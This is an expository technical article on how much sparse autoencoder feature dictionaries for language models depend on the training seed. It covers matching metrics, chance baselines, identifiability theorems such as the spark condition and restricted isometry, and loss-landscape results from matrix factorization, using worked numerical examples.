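# Seed dependence of learned feature dictionaries and the reliability of interpretability findings

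## What a feature dictionary is and how two training runs are compared

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can interpret. Each part is called a feature, and an SAE's features make up its dictionary. SAEs are a standard tool of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research in which researchers try to explain what a model does from its internal computations. Safety is a large part of their appeal, since some researchers hope that a complete list of a model's features would let them check, for instance, that the model never lies.

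That hope assumes there is one list to find. But training an SAE starts from random numbers, and two runs that differ only in those numbers can produce noticeably different dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that two such dictionaries for Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, shared only 30 percent of their features. Anyone who studies just one of the two may be partly describing the result of chance in that run. How worrying 30 percent is depends on what counts as the same feature and how much agreement chance alone would produce.

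### Activations as sparse sums

A language model turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers and updates that list at each layer. The list at a given point in the network is called the activation. An activation with d numbers is a point in d-dimensional space, and each coordinate is, loosely speaking, one neuron. In the small version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model used in much of this research, d is 768.

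Reading an activation one neuron at a time often fails because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated things. Brains have something similar. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* that the human neuron famous for responding to pictures of Jennifer Aniston also responded to Lisa Kudrow, although these two are related because they starred in the same sitcom.

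*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) is the source of the usual explanation. A model has a use for more features than it has neurons, so it stores them as overlapping directions in the same space, and it gets away with this because only a few features matter at any one moment. In symbols, an activation h is approximately

h ≈ x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + xₙwₙ,

where the w's are fixed directions, n is much larger than d, the strengths x are never negative, and all but a handful of them are zero. With more directions than neurons, some neurons have to take part in several features.

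Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate the idea with colour. Suppose a network has two neurons and must store amounts of red, green and blue. It can give each primary its own direction in the plane, 120 degrees apart. This fits three features into two dimensions, but different colours can then land on the same point. For example, a dark red with one third red and no green or blue shares a point with a salmon that has full red and two thirds each of green and blue. If each colour can contain at most two primaries, salmon is excluded and each remaining point matches only one mixture. So the network can only be decoded because its features are sparse.

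All this is still a hypothesis for large language models. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, point out that polysemantic neurons can arise even when features do not outnumber neurons, and that models represent some concepts in ways that no single direction captures. If part of an activation is not a sparse sum of directions, no set of directions is correct for that part, and two SAEs trained with different seeds may approximate it differently. Paulo and Belrose raise the same possibility.

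### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE has two layers. The encoder takes an activation h and computes a code z, a list with one strength for each feature. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation from the code:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here σ is a function that sets most entries to zero, and the b's are constant offsets. Each feature has one row of W_enc, which detects it, and one column of W_dec, which is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. The columns of W_dec are the dictionary, and the number of columns, F, is the dictionary's width. The main experiments in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) use 16,384 features for the 768 dimensions of GPT-2, with at most 64 features active at a time.

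Training adjusts all these numbers to minimize

‖h − ĥ‖² + α·S(z),

averaged over a very large number of activations. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes codes that are not sparse, and α sets its weight. Ideally S would count the active features, but such a count is flat almost everywhere and gives gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure that does the training, nothing to follow. The classic substitute is the L1 penalty, the sum of all the strengths. It has a loophole: an SAE could halve every strength, double the length of every decoder direction, and so halve its penalty without becoming any sparser. Most training recipes close the loophole by holding decoder directions at length one.

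Four designs recur in the literature, and they differ mainly in how they make the code sparse:

- A ReLU SAE sets negative entries to zero and relies on the L1 penalty to push small ones down, which has the side effect of shrinking the strengths of features that really are present.
- A TopK SAE, the design that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, took to very large models, keeps the k strongest features for each activation and zeroes the rest, so it needs no penalty.
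- *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) applies the same budget to a whole batch of activations, so that a complicated one can use more than k features and a simple one fewer.
- *Jumping Ahead* (2024) introduces the JumpReLU SAE, in which each feature has its own learned threshold and counts as zero below it, with a penalty on the number of active features.

### What the seed controls

A computer produces "random" numbers from a starting value, the seed, and the same seed always gives the same numbers. In SAE training, the most important random choice is the initial value of every weight. The seed can also determine the order of the training data, or which data is used.

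Studies differ in what they vary between training runs, and their figures are comparable only when this is clear. Paulo and Belrose gave all their SAEs the same data in the same order, so only the initial weights differed. Gerasimov and colleagues did likewise, using one fixed seed for data sampling across all runs. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares an SAE trained on a full set of activations with one trained on a random fraction of it, so disagreement between the two combines the effects of the initial weights and the data sample. Taking the text from a different source adds another difference, since features also depend on the training dataset, as the post *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* stresses.

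A shared seed can also make agreement look better than it is. Balagansky and colleagues reported good matches between dictionaries from neighbouring layers in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in the collection began from the same seed, and they think the good matches probably depend on that.

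### Which dictionaries count as the same

Reordering the features of a trained SAE doesn't change what it computes, as long as each encoder row moves with its decoder column, so the order of features has no meaning. The length of a decoder direction has no meaning either, because doubling the length and halving the feature's strength leaves their product unchanged.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) formalize this in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*. Two dictionaries A and A′, written as matrices with one feature per column, are equivalent if A′ = APD, where P reorders the columns and D multiplies each by a nonzero number. That number may be negative, so a direction and its exact opposite also count as the same feature. This is standard in classical dictionary learning, where strengths can have either sign. It fits SAEs less well,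 because when strengths cannot be negative, a feature cannot replace one that points in the opposite direction. Gerasimov and colleagues keep the sign and would count those two as different.

To compare two real dictionaries, researchers first match the features of one with those of the other. They measure how close two features are by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between their directions, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposite ones. The Hungarian algorithm then finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Its running time grows with the cube of the number of features. According to EleutherAI, the research group where Paulo and Belrose work, matching two dictionaries of 131,000 features took eight hours and more than 300 gigabytes of memory.

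A small case shows how this goes. Let dictionary A be the colour triangle, with directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees. Let a second run produce dictionary B, with directions at 240, 0 and 170 degrees, in that order. The cosines are:

| | B1 (240°) | B2 (0°) | B3 (170°) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 (0°) | −0.50 | 1.00 | −0.98 |
| A2 (120°) | −0.50 | −0.50 | 0.64 |
| A3 (240°) | 1.00 | −0.50 | 0.34 |

The dictionaries look unrelated when compared position by position. The best pairing matches A1 with B2, A3 with B1, and A2 with B3, at cosines of 1, 1 and 0.64. So B contains A1 and A3 exactly, in a different order, and its remaining feature, B3, is 50 degrees away from A2.

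The table also shows why the sign and the one-to-one rule matter. If the comparison ignored both, B3 would be matched to A1, because their similarity is 0.98 in absolute value. B3 would then look like a copy of A1, even though it points in almost exactly the opposite direction and B2 already matches A1.

### Three measures of agreement

Song and colleagues summarize a comparison by its average. Their pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC) is the mean absolute cosine over the best one-to-one pairing:

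PW-MCC(A, B) = (1/F) · max Σ |cos(aᵢ, b_π(i))|,

where the maximum runs over all pairings π. For the triangle example it is (1 + 1 + 0.64)/3, or 0.88. With more than two runs, Song and colleagues average over all pairs of runs.

Paulo and Belrose instead count shared features. They run the matching twice, once on decoder directions and once on encoder rows, and call a feature shared if both matchings give it the same partner and both cosines are at least 0.7. EleutherAI's reason for the cut-off is that it excludes more than 99 percent of the features for which the two matchings disagree. If the encoder rows in the example point the same way as the decoder directions, two of the three features (67 percent) are shared.

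Suppose a third run produces dictionary C, which is A with every direction turned by 28 degrees. Each feature in C has a cosine of 0.88 with its partner in A, so PW-MCC is 0.88, the same as for B. But 100 percent of C's features count as shared. C reproduces none of A's directions exactly, while B reproduces two.

In high dimensions the gap can be far wider. A PW-MCC of 0.69 could mean that every matched pair has a cosine of 0.69, so that no feature counts as shared, or that 69 percent of the pairs are identical and the rest perpendicular, so that 69 percent count as shared. The difference matters to someone who wants to know whether a particular feature would turn up again. Paulo and Belrose's results look more like the second case. Their matched cosines form two clusters, one high and one low, which makes a cut-off between them reasonable. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with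 Weight Regularization* (2026) reports both an average and shares above a threshold, which seems better than reporting either alone.

Neither PW-MCC nor a share from two runs reliably shows whether a single feature is stable. To measure this, Gerasimov and colleagues train many SAEs, pick one as the anchor, and calculate, for each anchor feature, the fraction of the other runs that contain a feature with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7 with it. This fraction estimates the feature's reappearance probability. If A is the anchor and B and C are the other runs, A1 and A3 score 1, while A2 scores one half because B has no feature close enough. Two comparisons are far too few for a reliable estimate, and Gerasimov and colleagues use 95. They call a feature stable if it reappears in at least 95 percent of runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5 percent.

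Their rule allows two anchor features to be matched to the same partner, which avoids the computation the Hungarian algorithm requires. This makes little difference on real dictionaries, since when they repeated the analysis with one-to-one matching, the two sets of matched features overlapped by about 98 percent.

### Agreement by chance

In the plane, any line lies within 30 degrees of one of the triangle's three lines, so its best absolute cosine with A is at least about 0.87. A dictionary of random directions would therefore score well.

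High-dimensional space is much roomier. The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions averages zero, with a typical size of 1/√d, which is 0.036 for d = 768. A feature looking for its best match gets F tries, and the largest of F such draws is roughly √(2 ln F) times the typical size. The best cosine to expect by luck is therefore about

√(2 ln F / d),

or 0.16 for a dictionary of 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Against that, a cosine of 0.7 is no coincidence: it is about 19 times the typical size.

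The baseline also helps interpret low cosines. Song and colleagues matched two TopK dictionaries of this width for Pythia-160M, a small research model whose activations also have 768 dimensions. Of about 16,400 matched pairs, 345 had a cosine below 0.2. The algorithm must match every feature, even if the closest available partner is barely closer than a random direction would be, as it was in these pairs.

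Still, 0.16 is only a first baseline, because real activations do not spread evenly in all directions. Dictionaries fitted to them concentrate in the same regions whether or not their individual features correspond. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features of their GPT-2 dictionaries effectively fill only 59 to 65 percent of the available dimensions. Using 460 dimensions in the formula, about 60 percent of the full 768, raises the chance level to about 0.21. A component shared by all the directions can raise it further. If every direction in both dictionaries had a component of 0.4 along the same axis, that alone would contribute 0.16 to the cosine between any two of them. These effects are too small to undermine a threshold of 0.7, but they make a PW-MCC of 0.3 hard to interpret.

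### Two ways for runs to disagree

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* gives conditions under which training on less data would still, in the limit of very large samples, lead to the same features. Two of these conditions matter just as much when only the seed changes. The first is that all the best solutions contain the same features, up to order. Otherwise, two runs can both reach a best solution and still return different dictionaries. The second is that training approaches a best solution. If it doesn't, one or both runs may miss the best dictionary even when only one exists.

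## When a sparse dictionary has only one solution

Successful training and a single best set of features are two of the four conditions of a theorem in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*. Two runs converge on the same features if all four hold:

- Both runs minimize the same objective, with the same architecture, sparsity rule and weighting of the data.
- The sample is large enough that the average loss on it closely matches the average over all possible activations.
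- Training gets close to the lowest loss that the sample allows.
- Every dictionary with the lowest possible loss contains the same features up to order, and a clear gap separates these features from any alternative set.

With enough data and successful training, each run ends near a minimizer of the true average loss. All such minimizers share one set of features, so the two runs must learn nearly the same features. The same argument applies to two runs with different seeds on the same data.

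The theorem describes a limit and gives no rate of convergence. With a finite sample, the encoder and decoder matchings can pair a feature with the same partner even when the cosine similarities are only moderate. The definition of a shared feature therefore needs a cosine cut-off as well as agreement between the two matchings.

The last condition in the list is identifiability. If activations really are sparse sums of some set of directions, we can ask, before any training, whether a different set could fit them equally well.

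### Rotations, and how sparsity rules them out

Without sparsity, the answer is yes. Suppose someone knows a matrix M and wants to find a matrix U with M = UUᵀ. Any rotation R satisfies RRᵀ = I, so

(UR)(UR)ᵀ = URRᵀUᵀ = UUᵀ = M.

The columns of UR point in different directions from those of U, and M gives no basis for choosing between them. Dictionaries have the same problem because Az = (AR)(Rᵀz), so rotating the dictionary and counter-rotating the codes leaves the reconstructions unchanged.

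Sparsity removes most of this freedom. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) explains why with an example of two features. Suppose the features lie along the two axes of a plane and every data point lies on one of those axes. If the features are rotated by 45 degrees, the point (1, 0), which needed one feature, needs both, each with a coefficient of about 0.71 in magnitude. Only quarter turns keep one active feature per point, and they only swap the features or flip their signs.

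*When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011) generalizes this in a corollary. A code is k-sparse if at most k of its entries are nonzero. If k is smaller than the length of the code, an invertible matrix that turns every k-sparse code into a k-sparse code can only reorder and rescale the entries.

A unique solution depends on features occurring in different combinations. Zhao notes that if two true features always occur together, no reconstruction objective can reliably separate them without further assumptions. The data then determine the plane that the two directions span, but other pairs of directions in that plane can fit just as well.

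### The spark condition

A dictionary can only be unique if it gives each activation a single sparse code. The spark condition expresses this requirement. A dictionary A satisfies it at sparsity k if, for any two k-sparse codes z and z′,

Az = Az′ implies z = z′.

The difference z − z′ has at most 2k nonzero entries, so the condition is equivalent to every set of 2k columns being linearly independent, meaning that no column in the set is a linear combination of the others.

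The three directions of the colour triangle add up to zero. Any two of them are independent, so the spark condition holds when one primary is active at a time (k = 1). It fails for k = 2 because red plus green gives the same point as minus one unit of blue. A network can still decode mixtures of two primaries correctly, because amounts of colour are never negative. The spark condition is therefore stricter than necessary for an SAE with non-negative strengths.

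In d dimensions, any d + 1 directions are linearly dependent, so an overcomplete dictionary can satisfy the condition only if 2k is at most d. An SAE with 64 active features in GPT-2's 768 dimensions is well within that limit. Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, show that a randomly drawn matrix within the limit satisfies the condition with probability one. Checking the condition for a particular matrix is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly for large matrices.

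### A uniqueness theorem and its use for TopK SAEs

Even a dictionary with unique codes is identifiable only if the data are varied enough. Hillar and Sommer prove that there is a set of k·C(F, k)² k-sparse codes that is varied enough for every dictionary A that satisfies the spark condition, where F is the dictionary's width and C(F, k) is the number of ways to choose k of its F features. If another dictionary B of the same width exactly reproduces the activations A produces from these codes, also using k-sparse codes, then B must equal A up to the order and scale of its features.

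For k = 1, every activation is a multiple of one column of A, so B must have a column along the same line. For larger k, the proof uses a counting argument. Each possible set of k active features in A contributes k·C(F, k) activations. B has only C(F, k) such sets, so at least k of those activations must share one set in B. These k activations span the whole subspace of the k features in A, so the k features in B must span the same subspace. The directions of single features can then be found by intersecting these subspaces. With k = 2, for example, the plane of features 1 and 2 and the plane of features 1 and 3 share only the line of feature 1.

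Song and colleagues apply the theorem to TopK SAEs. Two SAEs trained on the same data must have equivalent dictionaries under these conditions:

| Condition | How to check it |
|---|---|
| Every code has at most k active features | True by design |
| Reconstruction error is zero, or nearly so | Measure it |
| The encoder recovers a code from the activation that the decoder makes of it (the "round trip") | Measure the error on sampled codes |
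| The data include the codes that the theorem requires | Impossible, because the true codes are unknown |

A perfect round trip guarantees the spark condition. If two codes z and z′ decode to the same activation, the encoder returns a single code for that activation. Because the round trip is perfect, that code equals both z and z′, so z = z′.

No standard SAE can pass that test perfectly. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) proves that an encoder with one linear layer and a simple nonlinearity cannot recover every k-sparse code when there are more features than dimensions, though it can still recover most of them. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) makes the related point that such an encoder can miss a better sparse code even when the dictionary offers one. The spark condition can still hold, because it concerns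 only the decoder, but these encoder limits make near-zero reconstruction error harder to reach. The proof by Song and colleagues also assumes an encoder that keeps the k largest strengths in absolute value, including negative ones, whereas the usual TopK SAE outputs no negative strengths.

### How much data is enough

The sample count in the theorem grows extremely fast. With 16 features and k = 3 there are 560 possible active sets, and 3 × 560² is 940,800. With 16,384 features and k = 32, the count is about 10²⁰⁰. Later versions and random sampling bring it down, though not nearly far enough for real SAEs:

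| Result | Sufficient samples | F = 16, k = 3 | F = 16,384, k = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hillar and Sommer, specially constructed codes | k·C(F, k)² | 940,800 | about 10²⁰⁰ |
| Garfinkle and Hillar, specially constructed codes | F(k − 1)·C(F, k) + F | 17,936 | about 10¹⁰⁵ |
| Hillar and Sommer, k + 1 random draws from each active set | (k + 1)·C(F, k) | 2,240 | about 10¹⁰¹ |

If the active sets are also random, Hillar and Sommer's required sample count is the count in the last row divided by the accepted chance of failure. For a 5 percent chance of failure, the small case needs 44,800 samples. Song and colleagues used 50,000 in a synthetic test of exactly this size, so they probably had enough data. Their SAEs for Pythia-160M were trained on 500 million (5 × 10⁸) activations, far below any of the large counts.

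Real runs could still agree despite that shortfall, because the sample counts are sufficient but nobody has shown that they are necessary. They are so large because the proof has to exclude every possible alternative dictionary, including ones that divide the data among their active sets in very contrived ways. Far fewer samples might be enough to determine the features of a real model, but the theorem doesn't establish whether they are.

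Garfinkle and Hillar show that the data don't have to contain every possible active set, as long as each feature is the only one shared by some group of the sets that do occur. For example, if 16 features are arranged in a four-by-four grid and each row and each column is an active set, those eight sets are enough, because each feature is the only one in both its row and its column. The proof still requires an enormous number of samples from each set.

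The theorem also covers two complications that every real SAE faces. If the data contain a little noise, the error in the recovered directions is at most proportional to it. If the learned dictionary is wider than the true one, a weaker guarantee holds. In the grid example, each surplus feature removes the guarantee for one true feature, so a learned dictionary of width 20 must still contain at least 12 of the 16 true directions, while at width 32 the theorem guarantees none. Nobody knows how many features a language model has, so it is unclear how much of this guarantee would apply.

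### Restricted isometry

A dictionary can satisfy the spark condition and still come close to failing it. For example, two features with a cosine similarity of 0.95 are linearly independent, but replacing one unit of the first with one unit of the second moves the activation by only 0.32, compared with 1.41 for perpendicular features. If the reconstruction is already slightly inaccurate, the two codes are hard to tell apart.

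The restricted isometry property (RIP) puts a number on this. A dictionary has the property with constant δ if

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Az‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every code z of the given sparsity, so that decoding roughly preserves length. For two unit-length features with cosine c, the codes (1, 1) and (1, −1) change in squared length by factors of 1 + c and 1 − c, which makes δ equal to |c|.

To compare two k-sparse codes, apply the property to their difference, which has up to 2k nonzero entries. If both codes rebuild an activation to within a distance ε, then ‖A(z − z′)‖ is at most 2ε, and therefore

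‖z − z′‖ ≤ 2ε / √(1 − δ).

The codes can differ by up to 2ε when δ = 0, by up to almost 9ε when δ = 0.95, and without limit when δ = 1.

Checking the property directly is impractical because 16,384 features form about 10⁹⁹ sets of 32. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) relaxes it to an approximate version that covers only combinations of features that the data produce. For two activations drawn at random, the inequality must hold for all codes that use only features active in at least one of them. Any guarantee therefore applies only to the distribution of activations on which the SAE was trained.

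Nelson and colleagues estimate how well a dictionary does using a quantity that equals the sum of a feature's squared cosines with the other features in its pool, averaged over the pool. For ordinary TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M, with 80 features in each pool, this was 0.183, compared with about 0.10 for random directions in 768 dimensions.

The score of 0.183 is an average, but the approximate property concerns the worst combination in each pool. If some combination of the 80 features cancelled out completely, the property would fail for every δ below 1, but the average might rise by only slightly more than 1/80, or 0.013. So the score doesn't show that the property holds with a useful constant.

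### One dictionary, two codes

Researchers often use an SAE's codes, for instance to see which features were active on a sentence. Two runs could learn the same directions and still produce different codes. Nelson and colleagues prove that, for some dictionaries, any continuous k-sparse encoder has an alternative that reconstructs every activation equally well but activates different features on some of them, as long as the data use the ambiguous part of the dictionary.

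The construction places four features in one plane. With k = 2, let two of them lie along the axes, at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and let the others point along (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), scaled to length one. The activation (1, 1) is then the sum of the first two features. It is also 0.745 times the sum of the other two. Both codes have two active features and no error, and neither contains a negative strength, so a TopK SAE could return either. (For activations outside the wedge between the two slanted features, the alternative code needs a negative strength.)

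This dictionary violates the spark condition, and the theorem doesn't show that trained SAEs resemble it. But the theorem does mean that two SAEs with a PW-MCC of 1 don't necessarily assign the same codes, because PW-MCC compares only decoder directions.

### When dictionary and codes nearly agree

Nelson and colleagues' second theorem gives conditions under which both the dictionary and the codes are nearly identifiable. Take two SAEs that reconstruct almost every activation with an error of at most ε and satisfy approximate restricted isometry. Two further assumptions concern the codes:

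- **Richness.** Two randomly chosen codes must have some chance of sharing exactly one feature, whichever feature that is. For any two features, there must also be some chance that one appears in the first code and the other in the second, with no overlap between the codes.
- **Diversity.** Whenever a particular set of k features is active, the strengths must vary enough to fill some region of k-dimensional space.

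Then the two dictionaries and their codes agree up to order and sign, apart from errors that shrink to zero as ε does. Much as in the grid example, features that occur in different combinations can be located by their overlaps.

The original diversity assumption was too weak. Nelson and colleagues discovered this after the paper's acceptance, when they formalized the proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, with help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. They had assumed that each active set comes with a sufficiently varied batch of codes, but the proof requires such a batch among activations that also share an active set in the other SAE. The stronger assumption above fixes the proof. The Lean version covers non-probabilistic equivalents of the theorems.

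Real SAEs probably don't meet these conditions. The richness assumption fails if, for example, a feature for dogs fires only when a feature for animals does, because any two codes that share the dog feature then also share the animal feature. The error requirement is also demanding, because it applies to nearly all activations and not just to their average. On Pythia-160M activations scaled to length one, Nelson and colleagues' standard TopK SAE had an average squared error of 0.166, and the theorem gives no numerical bound for errors of that size. The theorem is more useful as a guide to what might make SAEs agree, and Nelson and colleagues modified the TopK design on that basis.

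### Activations dominated by one direction

The diversity assumption also fails when a code may use more features than are needed to represent the activation. Nelson and colleagues consider this case pathological, but Delisle and Tan (2026) show in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that something close to it is common in language models. A few dimensions of a model's activations can take extremely large values on certain tokens, so in the middle layers of the models they studied, 70 to 99.9 percent of the variance lies along a single direction, the first principal component.

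In the idealized case, every activation is a multiple a of one unit vector v. A single feature along v reconstructs positive multiples perfectly. But so does a pair of features that lean away from v in opposite directions:

d₊ = cos θ · v + sin θ · u and d₋ = cos θ · v − sin θ · u,

where u is any unit vector perpendicular to v. When both have strength a/(2 cos θ), the u parts cancel and the sum is exactly av. Two more features, pointing the opposite way, handle negative multiples. Delisle and Tan conclude that infinitely many TopK SAEs have zero error on this signal, provided that k is at least 2, the width at least 4 and the dimension at least 3.

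Two such solutions can look unrelated. Suppose one run uses u and another uses a vector u′ perpendicular to both u and v. Then the absolute cosine between any active feature of the first run and any active feature of the second is cos² θ. At θ = 60 degrees that is 0.25, so no active feature has a match at the 0.7 threshold. This happens even though both SAEs are perfect, and more data would not change it.

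An L1 penalty breaks the tie because it favors the smaller total strength. At 60 degrees, the two leaning features need a total strength of 2a, while a single feature along v needs only a. In general, when decoder directions have length one, the total strength is at least the length of the activation, and equals it only if every active feature points in the direction of v. A TopK SAE has no such penalty to break the tie.

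The cancellation also distorts measurements of a feature's importance. At θ = 75 degrees, removing one of the two features causes a squared error of about 3.7a², while removing both causes only a², because nothing is left to cancel. So a feature can look very important even though another run would work without it.

The result is an idealization, because real activations are not exact multiples of one vector. In GPT-2's middle layer, though, a single direction accounts for 97 percent of the variance.

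### Extremely sparse features

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, study when an SAE recovers the true features of its data. In their model, each true feature is independently zero with probability S. The SAE uses the same weights for encoding and decoding, and has no offsets or sparsity penalty. They find that, in general, the best solution doesn't recover the features' true strengths.

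One of their examples has three features, along (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), with strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The last two largely cancel, leaving the activation (0.5, 0.2). The SAE returns strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0, which are wrong but reconstruct the activation exactly with fewer active features. Two runs could well agree on them, so the error isn't a case of instability.

Recovery becomes exact as the sparsity S approaches 1, because an activation then almost never contains more than one feature. If the dictionary's width also equals the number of true features, the optimal solution is unique except for the order of the features. For larger widths, Cui and colleagues show that the true features still give an optimal solution, but they don't prove that it is the only one.

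Their proof also requires every pair of true directions to be at least 90 degrees apart. At most 2d directions in d dimensions can satisfy this, so the limit in 768 dimensions is 1,536, less than a tenth of a dictionary of 16,384. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) likewise groups the result with older work that relies on specific assumptions about the data. Even when all the assumptions hold, the theorem only identifies the best solution and doesn't show that gradient descent will find it.

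## Factorization problems in which every local minimum is a global one

Gradient descent trains an SAE by repeatedly taking a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Because it uses only the slope at the current point, it can stop at a spurious local minimum, where no small change lowers the loss even though a better solution exists elsewhere. If a loss has many spurious local minima, runs with different seeds can stop at different ones, even when the best dictionary is unique.

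Dictionary learning splits a matrix of data into two factors, a dictionary and its codes. For several related factorization problems, mathematicians have proved that the loss surface is benign, meaning that every local minimum is a global minimum.

### How gradient descent leaves a saddle point

At a critical point, the slope is zero in every direction, and the curvature usually determines the type of point. If the loss curves upwards in every direction, the point is a local minimum. If it curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others, the point is a saddle, like the top of a mountain pass. The curvature along any unit vector v is vᵀHv, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives.

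Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers*, proved that gradient descent from a random start has zero probability of converging to a saddle with a direction of negative curvature, if the loss is smooth and the steps are small enough. Close to a saddle, a step of size α multiplies the distance along each principal direction by 1 − αλ, where λ is the curvature in that direction, so the distance shrinks if λ is positive and grows if it is negative. To converge to the saddle, a run must start with no component along the directions of negative curvature, and a random start almost surely has one.

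Later work extends this result to cases that matter for factorizations. *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers* (2016) covers critical points that form continuous families, which happens when solutions can be rotated freely. *First-order Methods Almost Always Avoid Saddle Points* (2017) covers methods that update one block of variables at a time, and gradient descent on curved surfaces such as the set of unit-length vectors.

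Gradient descent may still escape saddle points slowly. Du, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points*, showed that plain gradient descent can need exponentially many steps from fairly natural random starts, while adding small random perturbations reduces the number to a polynomial. Training on random batches of data also adds noise, but Lee and colleagues caution that this noise often doesn't vary enough in every direction for the guarantees that rely on noise to hold.

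### The rank-one case

The simplest factorization problem is to approximate a symmetric matrix M by uuᵀ, where u is a single vector. The loss is

f(u) = ¼‖uuᵀ − M‖² = ¼(‖u‖⁴ − 2uᵀMu + ‖M‖²),

where ‖M‖² is the sum of the squared entries. Differentiating once and twice gives

gradient: ‖u‖²u − Mu

Hessian: 2uuᵀ + ‖u‖²I − M.

The gradient is zero when Mu = ‖u‖²u. So a critical point is either zero or an eigenvector of M, scaled so that its squared length equals its eigenvalue. For M = diag(2, 1), with e₁ and e₂ as the unit vectors along the axes, there are five:

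| Critical point | Loss | Curvature along e₁ | Curvature along e₂ | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | −2 | −1 | Local maximum |
| ±e₂ | 1.00 | −1 | 2 | Saddle |
| ±√2·e₁ | 0.25 | 4 | 1 | Global minimum |

The lowest loss is 0.25 and not zero because a rank-one matrix can't reproduce both eigenvalues.

The solution at e₂ fits the smaller eigenvalue but not the larger one. The curvature towards e₁ is −1 there, so a run with any component along e₁ moves away from e₂. With a step size of 0.1, a component of one millionth grows by 10 percent per step and reaches 0.1 after about 121 steps. A run ends at e₂ or −e₂ only if it starts exactly on the e₂ axis, and at zero only if it starts there.

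The same argument works for any M whose largest eigenvalue λ₁ is positive. Let u be a nonzero critical point with a smaller eigenvalue λ, and let z be a unit eigenvector for λ₁. Since z is perpendicular to u, the curvature at u towards z is λ − λ₁, which is negative. At the critical point u = 0, the curvature towards z is −λ₁, which is also negative. So every critical point that is not an eigenvector for λ₁ has a downhill direction.

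When the largest eigenvalue is unique, all runs find the same direction up to sign. But if M is the 2 × 2 identity matrix, both eigenvalues are 1 and every unit vector has the minimal loss of 0.25, so two seeds can return perpendicular vectors even though the landscape is still benign.

### Matrix completion and other low-rank problems

In matrix completion, the task is to fill in a matrix from a sample of its entries, for example to predict how users would rate films they haven't seen. Ge, Lee and Ma (2016), in *Matrix Completion has No Spurious Local Minimum*, study a symmetric d × d matrix M = ZZᵀ, where Z has r columns and r is much smaller than d. They look for a matrix X of the same shape as Z that minimizes

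½ Σ (Mᵢⱼ − (XXᵀ)ᵢⱼ)² + R(X),

where the sum runs over the observed entries and R penalizes rows of X that are too long. With high probability, every local minimum satisfies XXᵀ = M, given three assumptions:

- The sample contains each entry independently with probability p, and p is at least a polynomial in the rank, log d and the two constants below, divided by d.
- No row of Z is much longer than is typical. (Otherwise most of M could sit in a few entries that the sample misses.)
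- The ratio of Z's largest singular value to its smallest is bounded.

Their proof starts from the rank-one case M = zzᵀ, where z has length one and all entries of M are observed. At a local minimum x, the gradient condition is (zzᵀ − xxᵀ)x = 0. Multiplying it by x gives ⟨x, z⟩² = ‖x‖⁴. The curvature towards z can't be negative, so ‖x‖² + 2⟨x, z⟩² is at least 1, which makes ‖x‖² at least 1/3. Multiplying the gradient condition by z gives ⟨x, z⟩(1 − ‖x‖²) = 0. The inner product can't be zero, because its square is at least 1/9, so x has length one and must be z or −z.

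Each step of the argument concerns a sum over matrix entries. A large enough random sample gives nearly the same sums, so the argument still holds when most entries are missing. It also holds when there are random errors about as large as the entries themselves.

The random sample is essential. *Factorization Approach for Low-complexity Matrix Completion Problems* (2021) constructs n × n problems of rank r, with particular patterns of observed entries, that have at least 2ⁿ⁻²ʳ − 1 classes of spurious local minima. For n = 20 and r = 1, that is at least 262,143. The construction slightly perturbs a problem that has exponentially many equally good solutions. One class of solutions stays best, and local minima remain near the others. A similar mechanism could plausibly affect SAEs. If several dictionaries fit the activations almost equally well, a small advantage for one of them might not remove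 the minima around the rest.

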